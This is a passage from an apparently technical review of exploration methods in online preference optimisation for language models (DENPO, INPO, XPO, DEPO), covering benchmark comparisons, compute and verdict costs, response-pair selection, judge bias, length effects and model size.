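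At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. At the largest, it scored 28 points higher than INPO on AlpacaEval 2, but mainly because INPO had fallen below the starting model. Poor exploration is an unlikely cause of that fall, since a learner that never finds better responses should stay near its starting point. INPO's training target for each pair of responses is proportional to the step size η, so a larger step trains the policy to change their relative odds much more. Nan and colleagues also reduced the KL weight at the two largest step sizes, which weakened the restraint on how far the policy could move.

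Two features of DENPO could prevent this collapse without any exploration. Its likelihood term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and it sets its targets differently from INPO. INPO's target is η/2 in favour of the winner, however close the two responses are in quality. DENPO compares both responses with four opponents from the current policy, and its target presumably depends on the difference in their win rates. The target would then be η/4 if one response beats three opponents and the other beats two, and zero if both beat the same number, so close pairs would have less influence on the policy.

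Nan and colleagues attribute the results to stabilization and exploration together but report no run with only one of them. An informative control would keep the likelihood term and the four opponents but draw both responses from recent policies instead of using the explorer. The explorer was also used in the default setting and didn't help there, which is some evidence against a large effect from exploration. But DENPO's explorer exaggerates the latest change in the policy, so it may explore more when the steps are larger.

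Comparing the methods at their best settings is fairer than comparing them at the largest step. At those settings, DENPO leads by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the smaller judge, by 2.1 with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, and by 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The 4.6-point lead is more than seven times its standard error. The other two leads are only about 2.5 times theirs, which is suggestive with three runs per method. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the difference is 0.05 and could easily be due to chance.

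### Matching the cost

DENPO also used more computation per round than INPO or XPO. On eight H100 processors, one round took 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO and 12.5 for XPO, partly because DENPO trains two policies. It made almost three times as many optimisation steps as INPO. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of rounds therefore favours DENPO if computation is the main constraint.

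To compare the methods at similar compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, which took 45.9 GPU-hours, compared with 47.9 for three rounds of DENPO. INPO finished at 45.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and DENPO at 57.9. Most of that gap arose because INPO declined after reaching 54.0 earlier in the run. A developer would presumably keep the best version, which leaves a difference of about 4 points in a single pair of runs. More training didn't let INPO catch up, but the experiment doesn't identify which part of DENPO made the difference.

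DENPO compares more favourably with INPO when judged by the number of verdicts used. INPO's tournament needs ten verdicts per prompt, while DENPO needs eight. After two rounds and 320,000 verdicts, DENPO averaged 56.2 on AlpacaEval 2 over three runs. INPO averaged 53.7 after three rounds and 600,000 verdicts. If verdicts cost much more than computation, DENPO is the better choice in this set-up, whether its advantage comes from exploration or from stability.

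XPO scored 47.1 in the same experiment, well below INPO, although it explores deliberately and generated twice as many responses. This doesn't show that exploration is harmful, because the two methods use different losses and the experiment includes only one configuration of XPO. Comparing complete algorithms reveals little about the effect of exploration. Online DPO with XPO's exact settings would have been a better control for XPO's exploration bonus.

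### Choosing which two responses to compare

Many developers generate several responses, rank them with a reward model and train on the best and the worst. If quality is normally distributed, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. The larger gap gives a clearer training signal. Generating more responses also raises the chance of getting a rare one, but the selection doesn't account for uncertainty.

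Xie and colleagues compared their results with a model that Dong and colleagues had trained from the same starting model, using the best and worst responses to each prompt. Xie and colleagues report that it used eight responses per prompt, although Dong and colleagues describe generating 16. On AlpacaEval 2, the best-and-worst model scored 31.7, XPO 29.4, and DPO with two random responses 27.3. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2, DPO 24.9, and the best-and-worst model 23.1. On GSM8K, the best-and-worst model scored 78.6, XPO 76.0, and DPO 72.9.

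A heuristic that ignores uncertainty thus gained more than XPO on two benchmarks and did worse on the third. It needed at least four times as many responses, and Xie and colleagues used the finished model instead of training their own version, so other differences may have contributed. Similarly, Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with a large quality gap train better policies than uncertain pairs. A fair test of an exploring method should therefore include a best-and-worst baseline with the same number of responses. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a gain from clearer preferences for a gain from exploration.

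Another option is to draw the two responses from different versions of the policy. In XPO's theory, one comes from the reference policy, but Xie and colleagues drew both from the current policy in their language-model experiment. Chen and colleagues, like Li and Yan, argue that comparisons against a weak reference policy have predictable outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which policies generate the response pairs in DEPO. The final average reward on AlpacaEval prompts was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting model. The final average rewards of DPO, XPO, POPO and DEPO all lay between −0.02 and 0.66. The choice of sampler therefore changed the average reward much more than the choice of bonus did, although it changed the win rate by only 0.8 points.

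The result fits Chen and colleagues' argument, but it could also reflect the fact that neither response in the mixed pairs came from the current policy. Comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the starting model would separate these effects. Still, the experiment does not support the idea, which the theorems for XPO and greedy sampling might suggest, that reference samples are needed for coverage. With a well-trained starting model and only three rounds, the current policy's responses probably still vary enough to cover most useful ones.

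### Judges, length and over-optimisation

Language models supplied most of the verdicts in these experiments, which makes them affordable but introduces errors that exploration can make worse. A judge may overrate some unusual responses. An exploring learner is more likely to find these responses, and each verdict then reinforces them. If the same model also scores the final policy, the result looks like successful exploration. This is a particular concern for DEPO's in-domain tests, which use the training judge for evaluation, and apparently for GEB's too.

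Using a different judge for evaluation reduces the problem, but the size of a gain can still depend on the choice of judge. In Nan and colleagues' experiment, a reward model from the Skywork series labelled the training pairs and GPT models scored the policies. DENPO's largest lead over INPO was 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and less than half that with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o-mini also judged Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so the four scores are not independent evidence.

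INPO's Arena-Hard score fell to 33.8 after six rounds, below the untrained model's 36.4. This may be an example of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving according to the training judge while getting worse according to others. Unstable updates could also explain the decline. Distinguishing the two would require the Skywork model's scores for the same policies, which would point to over-optimisation if they rose and to instability if they fell.

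Response length can also mislead, because bonuses such as XPO's can favour longer responses and many judges prefer them. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this, but a plain reward-model win rate does not. Nan and colleagues capped training responses at 512 tokens, which limits how much length could raise scores. Reporting the average response length next to each score would let readers check for this effect.

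The choice of training judge also affects whether an experiment tests general preferences. DENPO is designed for preferences that may be cyclic, but its training judge, the Skywork model, gives each response a single score, so the preferences in the training data are transitive. XPO assumes a reward score, but Xie and colleagues trained it with a pairwise preference model that can represent cycles. Ye and colleagues combined a general-preference method with a pairwise judge but had no passive online baseline. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether exploration helps more when preferences are cyclic.

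### Model size

All the policies in these experiments are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the starting models date from 2023 or 2024. It is hard to predict how the results would change with model size. A larger model probably gives good responses to routine prompts more often, which leaves less to discover through exploration. On problems at the limit of its ability, correct answers would still be rare, and exploration might help as it did on the filtered mathematics problems. Researchers could test this by applying Li and colleagues' filter to models of several sizes, so that each trains only on problems it rarely solves, and measuring the gain over passive sampling with equal numbers of responses and verdicts.
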